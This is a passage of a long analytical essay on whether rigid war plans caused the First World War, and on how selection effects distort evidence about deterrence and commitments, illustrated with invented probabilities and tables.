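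Van Evera supports this account with an explicit counterfactual. If Europe's leaders had understood the strength of the defence, they would have felt less need to mobilize first, and armies that did mobilize could have manned their own trenches instead of crossing frontiers. Leaders would have had more time to correct mistakes. The war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would probably have remained a small one that few people would now remember.

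Each step is plausible, but the change is large. Scott Sagan, another political scientist, objected in 1986 that the great powers had chosen offensive plans partly to protect their allies. France could relieve pressure on Russia only if it could attack Germany, and Germany could help Austria-Hungary only if it could threaten Russia. If armies had been purely defensive, a power might have found it easier to attack its neighbour's ally, which could have led to smaller wars that upset the balance of power. In Fearon's terms, Sagan denies that Europe without the cult of the offensive would otherwise have been the same as it was in 1914.

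### The case that leaders chose war

The main alternative to this account is the Fischer school's view that Germany's leaders wanted the war. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that they meant to fight before Russia became too strong.

Van Evera's own evidence gives this view some support. Moltke told the German foreign minister in May 1914 that Russia would complete its rearmament in two or three years and that Germany should try to provoke a war before then. Bethmann later admitted that the war had been, "in a certain sense", a preventive war. A state starts a *preventive* war because it expects to be weaker later, and a *preemptive* war because it sees an advantage in moving first or fears that the other side is about to do so. Rigid mobilization plans can explain why a state felt it had to move first, but not why Moltke wanted a war two months before the crisis.

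Historians still disagree about how far this explains Germany's behaviour, as *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) shows. In that exchange, Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war even to a limited punishment of Serbia, because it might never have a better opportunity to fight Russia. If he is right, the exact order in which the powers mobilized is a distraction. Stephen Schuker broadly agrees with Copeland. French and Russian officers also argued for fighting sooner, but Schuker thinks they had much less influence over their governments than German officers had.

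Marc Trachtenberg rejects much of Fischer's case but also doubts the war-by-timetable explanation. On his view, Russia's leaders understood the risk they were taking. They knew that their preparations of 24 and 25 July might provoke Germany, which is why they tried to hide them, and that Germany's plan depended on mobilizing faster than Russia. General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilization section, later wrote that the war was already decided after 24 July and that the telegrams between governments were mere staging. Trachtenberg thinks this goes too far, because a settlement was still possible several days later.

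Trachtenberg's second objection is that military preparations helped bring about the bargaining they are supposed to have interrupted. The great powers took a serious interest in compromise only when war had become a real danger, and the preparations had created much of that danger. Without the preparations, the powers would have had much less reason to negotiate. It is therefore again inconsistent to imagine the crisis without the Russian measures but with Bethmann's late search for peace, which those measures prompted.

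In 2007, Keir Lieber challenged the theory of the cult of the offensive. He argued that Germany's leaders expected a long and bloody war rather than a short and easy one, and went ahead because they wanted to dominate the continent. Research by the historian Stig Förster partly supports this. Studies within the German General Staff had concluded that the army could not achieve the planned encirclement of the French, and Moltke feared a long struggle. Yet Germany had made few economic preparations for one, and in peacetime spent only about 3.5% of its national income on the military. Förster found this hard to reconcile with any rational plan, whether for a long war or for peace.

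A defender of Van Evera could reply that even a general who expects a long war may fear losing the first battles. Joffre's worry about losing territory and Moltke's about Liège made sense even without the prospect of a quick victory. But not every general feared a short delay. The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, at one point seemed content for Germany to mobilize two or three days after Russia, since Germany could still finish mobilizing first.

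A third approach, taken in Jack Levy's 1990 article on the crisis, examines each government's preferences among the possible outcomes and the constraints on its choices, so it need not treat the war as either a trap or a plot. Van Evera proposes that Germany preferred a continental war against France and Russia to the status quo, and the status quo to a world war that also included Britain. If that is correct, Germany could have ended up with the outcome it liked least just by misjudging Britain, even if no timetable forced it to act.

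Much of the testimony comes from people with reputations to protect. Levy observes in a later discussion of counterfactuals that political leaders use them to defend their decisions and distance themselves from failures. After 1918, former ministers had good reason to recall that events had been out of their control. Telegrams from the time are better evidence on this point than memoirs, though governments also wrote telegrams to blame others.

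### What if Germany had been able to fight only in the east?

On the evening of 1 August, the Kaiser thought Britain might keep France out of the war, so he asked Moltke to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke replied that it was impossible to improvise the movement of millions of men, and that the result would be a disorganized mob without supplies. The General Staff had kept a separate plan for an eastern campaign up to date until 1913. We can imagine that it had continued to do so. This is a modest change, because planners had been doing that work only a year earlier.

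The documents support the claim that Germany had no usable plan for an eastern war. But by the time the Kaiser asked for one, he had ordered mobilization and his government was declaring war on Russia. A different plan could at most have changed which countries fought. It is doubtful that it would have kept France out. France was Russia's ally, and on 6 August, when both were already at war with Germany, President Raymond Poincaré feared that Germany would accept an American offer of mediation, because he thought a peace without victory would leave France exposed to new German threats.

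Britain is a better candidate. Germany's invasion of Belgium gave the British government a strong reason to fight and helped to unite a divided cabinet. Without the invasion, Britain might have joined later or stayed out. But German leaders hoped Britain would stay neutral. A plan that spared Belgium would have made that more likely, which could have made Germany more willing to go to war.

An eastern plan could also have given diplomats more time. Germany would not have needed to seize Liège or defeat France within weeks, so its army could have mobilized and waited. This counterfactual supports the commitment account of the war's scope and, to some extent, its timing, but it does little to show that Germany would otherwise have remained at peace.

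### What if Russia had mobilized only against Austria-Hungary?

Russia announced on 28 July that it would mobilize against Austria-Hungary the next day. Russian generals then told their government that they had no plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone. They said a partial mobilization would have to be improvised and would disrupt the railways so badly that the army could not mobilize properly against Germany afterwards. Sazonov and the generals pressed for general mobilization. Tsar Nicholas II approved it on 29 July, withdrew his approval that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and gave way on the afternoon of 30 July.

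On the surface, Russia's lack of a plan for partial mobilization is the best evidence for lock-in. Its leaders wanted a limited measure, but their own plans left them to choose between doing too much and backing down. The Tsar's hesitation also suggests that the missing plan mattered to him. But he was able to cancel the order for general mobilization on 29 July, which shows that one man could still reverse the decision.

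The counterfactual is whether Germany would have held back if Russia had had a good plan for partial mobilization and kept to it. On 29 July, Germany warned Russia that it would mobilize even if Russia mobilized only partially. Van Evera concludes that Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of the partial mobilization, before it knew of the general one. If so, a better Russian plan would have changed very little.

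Trachtenberg draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same hours. Until 29 July, Bethmann had thought Russia was bluffing. When he learned of the partial mobilization, he changed course, and at three in the morning on 30 July he demanded that Vienna accept negotiations. He told the Austrians that Germany refused to be dragged into a world conflagration. On this account, partial mobilization helped the cause of peace by convincing Bethmann that the danger was real, but general mobilization then left too little time for the change in German policy to take effect.

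Both accounts are possible, and Trachtenberg thinks that Bethmann felt pulled in both directions. Russia had begun large-scale secret preparations before it announced any mobilization, and German intelligence had noticed. Moltke warned on 28 July that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day. A counterfactual in which Russia threatens only Austria-Hungary would therefore also have to remove those earlier preparations. On balance, this case favours the view that leaders chose to run the risk, although the absence of a partial plan probably brought the crisis to its decisive point sooner.

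### What if Austria-Hungary had halted in Belgrade?

On 28 July the Kaiser read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum and thought it removed any reason for war. He suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, which lay just across the border, and hold it as a guarantee while the powers negotiated. Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, made a similar proposal the next day. This "halt in Belgrade" is the smallest change of the three, because leaders proposed it at the time and Austria-Hungary only had to accept it.

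There was some basis for a settlement. Sazonov had told the German ambassador on 27 July that the powers should build a "golden bridge" for Austria-Hungary. Grey told Germany on 29 July that he could obtain full satisfaction for Austria if it accepted mediation. By 31 July he was ready to have nothing more to do with the consequences if France and Russia rejected a reasonable German proposal. This would have given both sides a strong incentive to agree.

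The evidence against this counterfactual is also strong. Bethmann passed on the Kaiser's idea but told his ambassador in Vienna to avoid giving the impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria-Hungary back. The Austrians had decided to crush Serbia, and they continued the war after Bethmann's more urgent telegram of 30 July. Sazonov insisted on Serbia's sovereign rights and told his ambassador in Paris to reject any pressure for moderation. Trachtenberg is astonished by how little attention any government gave to the terms of a possible settlement.

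Peace by this route required three steps, and each one lowered the odds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 30% chance that Vienna would accept, a 50% chance that Russia would then stop mobilizing, and a 50% chance that the powers would then agree on terms. The chance of peace by this route would be 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. If slower war plans had given everyone another week, and this had raised the three figures to 50%, 60% and 60%, the chance would have been 18%. Rigid plans could therefore have mattered a good deal even if war was likely anyway.

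The halt in Belgrade therefore offers some evidence for both views. Vienna was free to accept and refused, which fits the view that leaders chose war. Yet Grey and Bethmann began to press for a settlement only when the armies were already preparing, and the military timetable left them almost no time. Luigi Albertini, who wrote a large study of the crisis, regretted that Grey had not acted six or seven days earlier, a criticism that faults Grey's delay as much as the speed of the railways.

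### Causing a war, hastening it and widening it

The three counterfactuals suggest that a war plan can cause a war that would otherwise never have happened, bring forward a war that would have come later, or draw more countries into a war. People who say that the plans "caused the First World War" often don't distinguish between these effects.

Imagine 100 versions of July 1914, each with more flexible war plans but otherwise as similar as possible. The following figures are only an illustration.

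| What happens without the rigid plans | Number of versions | Effect of the actual plans |
|---|---|---|
| No war between great powers for many years | 20 | They caused the war |
| A similar war within a few years | 25 | They hastened it |
| A war in 1914 between fewer powers | 25 | They widened it |
| Much the same war in 1914 | 30 | They made little difference |

Someone with these beliefs could truthfully say that the plans made an important difference in 70 of the 100 versions, but the plans turned a long peace into a war in only 20. The other 50 still matter, because a war that Britain stayed out of might have killed far fewer people, and a three-year delay might have let governments settle their differences or new leaders take office. But the usual lesson from 1914, that commitments can start a war nobody wants, depends on the first row.

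Showing that the plans mattered more than Germany's wish to fight would take two further thought experiments. As Fearon explains, comparing two causes means removing each in turn while keeping the other. In the first experiment, Germany is eager for war but has flexible plans, and in the second, it is peaceful but has the Schlieffen Plan. General war looks more likely in the first, since a government that wants a war can usually find a way to start one. A peaceful Germany would probably have restrained Austria-Hungary at the beginning of July, long before the railways mattered.

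### How experts judge what might have been

Experts' judgements about such alternatives depend partly on how the question is framed. Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow tested this in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), a series of studies with specialists in world politics. In one experiment, the experts looked back on the Cuban missile crisis and estimated, for each day from 16 to 29 October 1962, how likely a peaceful ending was at that point. They also estimated the chance that the crisis would end more violently than it did.

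These two probabilities should add up to 100%. When experts judged all the more violent endings together, the total was only slightly higher. The researchers then divided the violent endings into six types. The fighting could stay local or spread beyond the Caribbean. In each case it could cause fewer than 100 casualties, cause more with conventional weapons only, or involve nuclear weapons. When experts judged the six types separately, their estimates for violent endings added up to much more, and the total rose well above 100%.

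Suppose an expert puts the chance of peace at 70% and the chance of any violent ending at 32%. The expert then considers six violent endings one at a time and gives each 10%. The violent endings now add up to 60%, which brings the total with peace to 130%, even though nothing about the crisis has changed. Describing a possibility in detail makes it easier to imagine, and people tend to treat what they can easily imagine as more likely.

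Tetlock and Lebow also found that experts who believed strongly in general laws of world politics, such as the stabilizing effect of nuclear deterrence, were more likely to reject scenarios in which a small change sent history in another direction. So were experts who preferred simple and definite explanations. Experts who were more comfortable with complexity took such scenarios more seriously, but they were also more easily influenced by the detailed list and more likely to give inconsistent probabilities.

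The same could easily happen with 1914. A historian who describes the halt in Belgrade, an earlier British warning, a calmer Tsar and several other routes to peace may conclude that war was easy to avoid, while one who treats peace as a single alternative may think war was almost certain. Historians can guard against this by estimating the probability of every outcome, including the actual one, and making the total 100%. In the invented example above, dividing each estimate by the total of 130% reduces the chance of peace from 70% to about 54%. This makes the estimates consistent but doesn't show which of the original ones was wrong.

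*Hindsight bias* usually works in the opposite direction. People who know how something ended tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving students an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who did not know the result gave the British, on average, about a 34% chance of winning. Students who were told that the British had won, and were asked to judge the chances from the same account, gave them about 57%.

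Because everyone who studies July 1914 knows that war followed, a telegram warning of disaster looks important, while a similar telegram from a crisis that ended quietly looks like routine exaggeration. *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a roundtable of historians on Cambridge Blog, began from the observation that recent scholars have described the war as improbable, partly because the powers had managed earlier Balkan crises without a general war. Those crises are hard to explain with a simple theory that mobilization timetables cause war. The powers already had mobilization plans during the Balkan crisis of 1912, and Austria-Hungary secretly mobilized troops near the Russian border, yet the great powers stayed at peace.

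The reply is that the plans had become more dangerous by 1914. Germany dropped its alternative eastern plan in 1913, and the memory of Austria-Hungary's secret mobilization made Russian commanders more anxious to move early. That may be right, but it means the danger came from a combination of plans, fears and decisions, not from rigid plans alone.

### How much July 1914 should count

People have drawn other lessons from the same war plan. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* uses the Schlieffen Plan to warn that countries with an advantage in AI may expect an easy victory. In that commentary, Germany's mistake was overconfidence. A government could be just as overconfident about a plan it was free to abandon at any time, so the example does not by itself support a lesson about commitment.

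Likelihood ratios, which compare how probable a piece of evidence is under two explanations, can make the dispute over 1914 more explicit. The first explanation is that lock-in turned a manageable crisis into a general war. The second is that Germany, perhaps along with others, was ready to fight anyway. All the percentages are judgements, and another reader could reasonably change them.

| Evidence | Probability if lock-in caused the war | Probability if leaders were ready to fight anyway | Ratio |
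|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders feared losing even a day | 90% | 70% | 1.3 |
| Generals told leaders that they could not change the plans | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Bethmann pressed Vienna to negotiate on 30 July | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Moltke had argued for an early war | 40% | 90% | 0.44 |
| Governments made little effort to agree on terms | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |

Multiplied together, these give a ratio of about 1.2 in favour of lock-in. The fear of delay and the generals' refusal to change their plans have a common source, so counting both in full probably overstates even this small lead. A reader who accepted Van Evera's account might reach a ratio of 4, while one persuaded by Copeland might put it at 0.4, which favours the view that leaders were ready to fight.

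There is one more step, because these ratios concern the cause of a single war. The general lesson is that early commitments greatly raise the risk of war. Suppose that, if the lesson is correct, 60% of general wars that follow rigid plans come about through lock-in, and that only 30% do if it is wrong. If historians could prove that lock-in caused the war of 1914, the case would have a likelihood ratio of 60 to 30, or 2, for the general lesson. Since they cannot, its ratio is closer to 1. If *r* is the ratio from the documents, the ratio for the general lesson is:

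**(0.6*r* + 0.4) / (0.3*r* + 0.7)**

The table below applies this to a reader who starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% probability) that the general lesson is correct.

| View of the documents | Ratio for lock-in in 1914 | Ratio for the general lesson | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Copeland's | 0.4 | 0.78 | 16% |
| Evenly balanced, with a slight lean to lock-in | 1.2 | 1.06 | 21% |
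| Close to Van Evera's | 4 | 1.47 | 27% |
| Lock-in proved beyond doubt | Unlimited | 2 | 33% |

A ratio between 1 and 1.5 therefore seems fair for July 1914. The case is stronger evidence that rigid plans can shorten the time for diplomacy and bring more countries into a war, because this narrower claim does not require showing that Germany would have kept the peace without them.

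## Allowing for the crises that never happened

When a commitment persuades a rival not to make trouble, there is no crisis for historians to study. Many strategists credit the American troops stationed in West Berlin with deterring a Soviet attack, for example, but an attack that never came leaves few records. Because a commitment that fails may lead to a famous crisis, a collection of famous crises is likely to overrepresent failed commitments.

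This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the factors that determine which cases are observed are related to the outcome under study. Researchers can cause one by choosing only cases that ended badly. Governments can too, because they decide which disputes to turn into crises. Better sampling can correct a researcher's choices, but even a complete list of crises would reflect governments' choices.

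### Choosing cases by how they ended

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes criticized studies that select cases by their outcome. Someone who studies only wars may find that rigid military plans came before every one, but can't tell from those cases whether rigid plans came before just as many crises that ended peacefully.

*Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996) considers it too harsh to conclude, as some methodologists do, that nobody can learn anything about the causes of war from wars alone. A study of wars can eliminate an explanation. If one war began without rigid plans, for example, such plans are not necessary for war. Such a study can also suggest new explanations to test elsewhere, and researchers can combine it with counterfactuals, as they have for July 1914.

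Researchers face a different problem when they do compare cases but include only the severe ones. In a simple example, every dispute has a danger score. A rigid commitment adds 3 points, and other causes add 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points, each equally often. Only disputes that score at least 7 become famous.

| | Scores of all disputes | Average | Scores of famous disputes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
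| With a commitment | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 7 | 7, 9, 11 | 9 |
| Without a commitment | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Across all disputes, a commitment adds 3 points. Among the famous ones it seems to add only 1, because a dispute without a commitment becomes famous only if its other causes are unusually strong. Those causes add 8 points in the famous dispute without a commitment and an average of 6 in the famous disputes with one, so the apparent effect of a commitment is 3 + 6 − 8 = 1. Collier and Mahoney give a similar example with a larger invented dataset. Their estimated effect of the main cause falls from 0.77 to 0.18 when the researcher keeps only the cases with high scores.

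Selection of this kind tends to make a major cause look weaker than it is, so someone who thinks commitments are dangerous could fairly argue that comparisons among famous crises understate the danger. Historians who study one extreme crisis closely run the opposite risk. They may find an unusual cause, such as Russia's lack of a plan for partial mobilization, and assume that it matters just as much in ordinary disputes. Tracing the steps within the crisis does not solve this problem, because the case is still unusual.

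Deterrence researchers have argued about this problem. Alexander George and Richard Smoke's *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974) describes a long series of crises in which deterrence failed. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal objected that hundreds of its pages cover almost nothing but failures. George and Smoke replied that they wanted to explain how failures differ. For example, some challengers act suddenly and present the defender with a finished result, while others probe cautiously to see how the defender will react. Collier and Mahoney accept that failures are the right cases for that question, but add that George and Smoke sometimes also use them to test whether deterrence theory is correct, which would require successes too.

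### How governments select themselves into crises

Researchers could study every crisis, including the forgotten ones, and still get the wrong answer. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) explains why, using a distinction between two kinds of deterrence. *General deterrence* works when a state decides not to challenge another. *Immediate deterrence* works when a state has made a challenge but backs down after the defender threatens to resist.

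Fearon describes a crisis as a sequence of four decisions:

1. The challenger decides whether to threaten another state.
2. The defender decides whether to answer with a threat of its own, for example by mobilizing troops.
3. The challenger decides whether to act on its threat or back down.
4. If the challenger acts, the defender decides whether to fight.

General deterrence fails if the challenger makes a threat at step 1. Immediate deterrence fails if the challenger goes ahead at step 3 despite the defender's answer. A leader who makes a threat and then backs down usually suffers politically at home, where rivals and voters may criticize the retreat. Fearon calls this harm an *audience cost*.

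Audience costs lead different challengers to make different choices. An opportunist hopes for an easy gain but is unwilling to fight, while a determined challenger is willing. Suppose each gains 10 points if the defender gives way. If the defender resists, the opportunist backs down and loses 10 points, while the determined challenger fights and loses only 2 because it cares so much about the issue. A challenge is then worthwhile for the opportunist only if the chance of resistance is below 50%, and for the determined challenger only if it is below 10/12, or about 83%.

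If an opportunist and a determined challenger both think the chance of resistance is 20%, both will challenge. A strong commitment by the defender might raise their estimate to 70%, and then only the determined challenger will go ahead.

A defender can infer that a state that challenges it despite a strong commitment is probably willing to fight, so a bluff is unlikely to succeed and could be embarrassing. A defender that still threatens to resist is therefore likely to mean it. But the challenger expected resistance from the start, so the threat gives it little reason to back down.

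When a defender has shown little interest in an issue beforehand, opportunists are more likely to challenge it, and the defender has more reason to bluff because it may be able to scare them off easily. Its threat is less believable but works more often, because these challengers were not willing to risk much.

Fearon concludes that, among crises that occur, the most credible threats should fail most often. In any particular crisis, making the defender's threat more credible should still make the challenger more likely to back down, so credibility does not cause the failures. The pattern appears only when researchers compare crises that began for different reasons.

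### What the German crises of 1903 and 1914 show

Fearon illustrates the argument by comparing two crises in which German leaders made different guesses about whether they would meet resistance. In 1902–1903, Germany used warships to press Venezuela to pay its debts. German diplomats had asked about the American position beforehand and expected no opposition. President Theodore Roosevelt then assembled a large naval force in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings. Germany agreed to arbitration, even though it was far from clear that Roosevelt would go to war over the debts.

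In July 1914, German leaders supported Austria-Hungary even though they knew that Russia might fight. According to his assistant's diary, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg thought a local war in the Balkans and a continental war with Russia and France were about equally likely. Russia's military preparations soon convinced German leaders that Russia was serious, but they did not abandon their ally, because they had accepted the risk of Russian resistance weeks before.

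Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia is an even clearer example. Leaders in Vienna expected Serbia to refuse and were ready to attack. When Serbia mobilized, its willingness to fight was credible, but those leaders had already taken it into account.

Britain is different because German leaders thought it less likely to intervene. Bethmann's appeal to Vienna on 30 July came soon after a British warning reached Berlin. Fearon thinks this warning did more to prompt the appeal than Russia's partial mobilization, which Trachtenberg emphasizes. If he is right, an earlier warning might have had a reasonable chance of preventing the wider war, even though the Germans would have had some reason to doubt it.

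These comparisons support Fearon's theory but don't prove it. Nobody knows what an earlier British warning would have achieved. Germany's decisions about Russia and Britain were also linked, since Russia might have been bolder with British support.

The comparison also concerns threats more than commitments in the strict sense. Fearon distinguishes a *costly signal*, which reveals how much a state already cares about an issue, from the kind of commitment Schelling described, which changes what the state will want to do later. Roosevelt's ships could reveal American resolve without forcing him to fight. A single act can do both. A public pledge, for example, can show that a leader cares and also make it more damaging to retreat. The same selection effect can arise in either case if potential challengers know about the commitment before they decide what to do.

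### Two counts of successful threats

Fearon developed this argument partly to explain a dispute between two pairs of political scientists. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 58 crises since 1885 in which one state threatened another and a third state threatened to defend the target. They concluded that the defender's threat succeeded in 34 of the 58, or 59%. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed 51 of these cases and accepted only ten as genuine tests of deterrence. At most two of the ten, or 20%, were successes.

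| | Cases accepted | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huth and Russett | 58 | 34 | 59% |
| Lebow and Stein | 10 | At most 2 | At most 20% |

The two pairs broadly agreed about what deterrence means but disagreed about what counts as evidence of it. Huth and Russett looked for observable behaviour, such as public threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein wanted historical evidence that the challenger seriously intended to attack and that the defender seriously intended to resist. They rejected most of the other cases because they found too little evidence of one intention or the other.

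Fearon points out that Lebow and Stein's stricter standard removes many of the cases in which threats should work best. The standard seems fairer because nobody can deter an attack that was never going to happen. But if an opportunist makes a doubtful threat and backs down when it meets resistance, historians may find no plan for an attack and leave the case out. The remaining cases involve more determined challengers, who are harder to stop, so we should expect a low rate of success even if deterrence often works.

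Lebow and Stein argued instead that deterrence fails for psychological reasons, because leaders under strong pressure ignore or misread the threats against them. Leaders may sometimes do this, but Fearon's argument shows that the low success rate is weak evidence that they do, since careful and well-informed leaders would produce much the same pattern.

The two sides also had trouble deciding what counts as a success. In 1938, Hitler wanted to attack Czechoslovakia and seems to have held back partly because Britain and France might fight, but Britain and France also pressed Czechoslovakia to give up the Sudetenland. Huth and Russett originally recorded the Munich crisis as a failure, while Lebow and Stein called it a partial success before changing their minds. In Fearon's reading, threats and concessions together prevented an immediate attack. A threat may also succeed by reducing the concessions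 a challenger can extract, even if the challenger never planned to invade.

*Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) tested the theory on Huth and Russett's 58 cases. If the theory is right, a defender's threats should fail more often when signs that it will fight are visible before the crisis. Alliances fit this prediction, since defenders were more likely to fight for an ally, but their threats were also more likely to fail. The same was true when the state under threat was close to the defender.

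The results for arms transfers and trade were more surprising. Defenders were less likely to fight for states with which they exchanged weapons, and their threats on behalf of those states were more likely to succeed. This fits the theory, although one might have expected arms transfers to be a sign of strong interest. The trade result does not fit, because defenders that traded heavily with a threatened state were more likely to fight and their threats were also more likely to succeed. The test therefore partly supports the selection argument.

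Military power should have a different effect from an alliance. Rivals of a much stronger defender will tend to avoid issues that it obviously cares about and challenge it where its interest is doubtful. When it unexpectedly resists, they are fairly likely to back down. Strong defenders may therefore have a good record in crises partly because of the issues their rivals choose.

### How 200 disputes can give opposite answers

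The same problem affects the claim that commitments lead to war. The following figures describe 200 imaginary disputes. In half of them, a government commits to defending its position before anyone makes a threat.

| | With a commitment | Without a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 100 | 100 |
| Disputes that become crises | 10 | 40 |
| Crises that become wars | 4 | 8 |
| Wars as a share of crises | 40% | 20% |
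| Wars as a share of all disputes | 4% | 8% |

A historian who studied only the 50 crises would find that those with a commitment were twice as likely to end in war, but studying all 200 disputes would show that a commitment halved the risk of war. Both calculations are correct, but the first leaves out the 90 committed disputes in which no crisis occurred.

Fearon's two types of challenger can explain these numbers. Suppose opportunists always back down before a war, while crises with determined challengers become wars half the time. The 40 crises without a commitment might involve 24 opportunists and 16 determined challengers, who cause 8 wars. The 10 crises with a commitment might involve only 2 opportunists and 8 determined challengers, who cause 4. The commitment has no effect on either type once a crisis has begun, and the rate of war is higher only because opportunists stayed away.

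Making claims only about crises does not avoid the problem, as Signorino (2002) explains in *Strategy and Selection in International Relations*, because the bias also affects comparisons within the sample. A researcher could correctly report that 40% of the crises with a commitment became wars, but would be wrong to conclude that the commitments had doubled the danger in those crises.

Even the comparison of all 200 disputes could be misleading, because leaders may avoid committing themselves where it would be most dangerous. For example, suppose that some disputes are mild and never lead to war, while others are volatile and sometimes do. Suppose also that a commitment doubles the chance of war in a volatile dispute, from 10% to 20%, and that leaders mostly commit themselves in mild ones.

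| | With a commitment | Without a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild disputes | 80 | 20 |
| Volatile disputes | 20 | 80 |
| Chance of war in a volatile dispute | 20% | 10% |
| Wars | 4 | 8 |

The totals are again 4 wars and 8 wars, but commitments now make war more likely. There would have been 20 wars if governments had committed themselves in all 100 volatile disputes, and 10 if they had committed themselves in none. Few wars followed commitments because leaders were cautious about when to make them.

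Studying only crises can also make commitments look safer than they are. A public pledge might provoke many minor confrontations that soon end without war. For example, 100 disputes with a commitment might produce 60 crises and 6 wars, while 100 without one might produce 15 crises and 3 wars. The share of crises that became wars would then be 10% with a commitment and 20% without, even though commitments had doubled the number of wars.

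The search for selection effects has no natural end. Before a state can challenge a commitment, a government must decide to make it, and before that other decisions must create the dispute. Signorino describes history as "one grand selection model" for this reason. But the size of the bias depends on how closely the earlier decisions are related to the later ones. If a government is committed for reasons that have little to do with the risk of war, such as an inherited treaty, comparing similar disputes with and without such a commitment may be fairly reliable.

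### How often wars begin with a rush to strike first

Counting wars is one way to check whether July 1914 was typical. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980. He classified only three (about 4.5%) as preemptive in the narrow sense that the attacker feared an imminent attack: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

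Judging by Reiter's count, the pressure to strike first seldom explains a war by itself. But the count depends on how he classifies motives, which are often mixed. Reiter treats Germany's attack in 1914 as preemptive, although Moltke had argued for a war months earlier. Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, also finds preemption in 1914, but his examples are the early Russian and French preparations.

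An advantage in moving first can also cause wars that are not preemptive. Van Evera distinguishes preemption from opportunistic war, in which a state attacks because surprise gives it a good chance of winning, whether or not it fears an attack. The same advantage can encourage governments to hide their preparations, as they did in July 1914, making a settlement harder to reach. A count of preemptive wars therefore sets a rough lower limit on the harm that such an advantage causes.

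Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, counted preventive wars as well as preemptive ones and got a much larger number. Lindley estimated that 19% to 33% of 79 wars from 1816 to 1997 were one or the other, with a best estimate of 29%, or about 23 wars. Lindley relied mainly on existing databases that identify which states wanted to change the status quo, and did not examine the motives for each war. If a state content with the status quo attacked one that was not, the war usually counted as preemptive or preventive.

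The databases do not record how soon the attacker expected to be attacked, so Lindley could not separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. Lindley's result is compatible with Reiter's, because most of the 23 could be preventive. The difference matters a great deal for the argument about commitment, because a government that fears a rival's growing power over the next decade may take its time deciding on war, without rushing to mobilize or relying on a plan it cannot stop.

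Both studies measure the share of wars that began in a certain way, but a government in a crisis needs to know how likely war is when both sides gain by moving first. To estimate that, researchers would also have to count the occasions when both sides had this incentive and nobody attacked. The same databases list 79 wars and about 2,300 disputes in which a state threatened, displayed or used force, so roughly one dispute in 29 became a war. That rate is an average for disputes in general. It includes many minor incidents and leaves out disputes that ended before anyone made a threat.

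A low rate of preemptive war can also result from caution. If leaders know that a rush to strike first is dangerous, they may avoid crises in which it could happen, which would make preemptive wars rare even though the danger is real. Preemption could also account for a much larger share of deaths than of wars, since one of Reiter's three preemptive wars is the First World War, which killed millions of people.

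### What collections of crises can add

Large collections of crises solve part of the problem, because they include episodes that few people remember. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) covers all 300 international crises that one such collection lists from 1963 to 2019, or about five a year. The famous cases from that period are a tiny and probably unrepresentative fraction.

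The study looked at the first three moves in each crisis: the challenger's opening act, the defender's response and the challenger's next step. It found that a challenger that opened without violence was less likely to provoke escalation if its strength and resolve were easy to see. States were also more likely to answer violence with violence, and restraint with restraint, when the stakes were low. These findings concern what leaders should do after a crisis has begun. The study also describes a dilemma relevant to commitment. A tough opening move may convince an opponent that a state is serious, but it can also make backing down more embarrassing for the opponent.

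Beardsley and colleagues acknowledge that general deterrence had already failed in every crisis they studied. Their data can help show whether a tough response calms or worsens a crisis, but not how many crises an earlier commitment prevented. Adding another 300 crises would make the estimates more precise, but the data would still omit the cases in which commitment prevented a crisis.

Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that researchers may learn to predict crises quite well, yet do little better than chance at predicting which will end in war. Leaders can see most of what researchers can see, including armies, alliances and public pledges, and they take it into account when they bargain. A crisis then often becomes a war because of something that at least one side did not know. If so, a study of crises might find that commitments make little difference to whether a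 crisis ends in war, even if they strongly affect which crises occur.

### Checking a lesson against the missing cases

Anyone who draws a lesson from famous crises can begin by listing comparable disputes that stayed quiet. The criteria for the list should not depend on how the disputes ended. For July 1914, it might include every dispute in the previous fifteen years between a great power and a state that another great power might defend. The list would then include some of the Balkan crises that ended without a general war, along with disputes in which nobody mobilized.

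Researchers often cannot list every dispute, but a rough count may be enough. In the first example above, 4 of the disputes with a commitment ended in war, as did 8% of those without one. The two rates would be equal if there were 50 disputes with a commitment. Ten disputes with a commitment became crises, so a researcher would need to judge only whether more or fewer than 40 others did not. If there were more than 40, war was less frequent in disputes with a commitment than in those without one.

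The value of a crisis as evidence also depends on who chose to enter it and what they expected. If the challenger already believed that the defender would fight, as Austria-Hungary did in 1914, the defender's failure to stop it is poor evidence about threats in general. A crisis in which resistance surprised the challenger, as it did Germany over Venezuela, is better evidence of whether a threat can change a challenger's mind.

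The direction of the bias depends on who avoided what.

| How the cases came about | Likely effect on the apparent danger of commitments |
|---|---|
| Commitments kept opportunists away, and the study includes only crises | Too high |
| Governments committed themselves where they already expected trouble | Too high |
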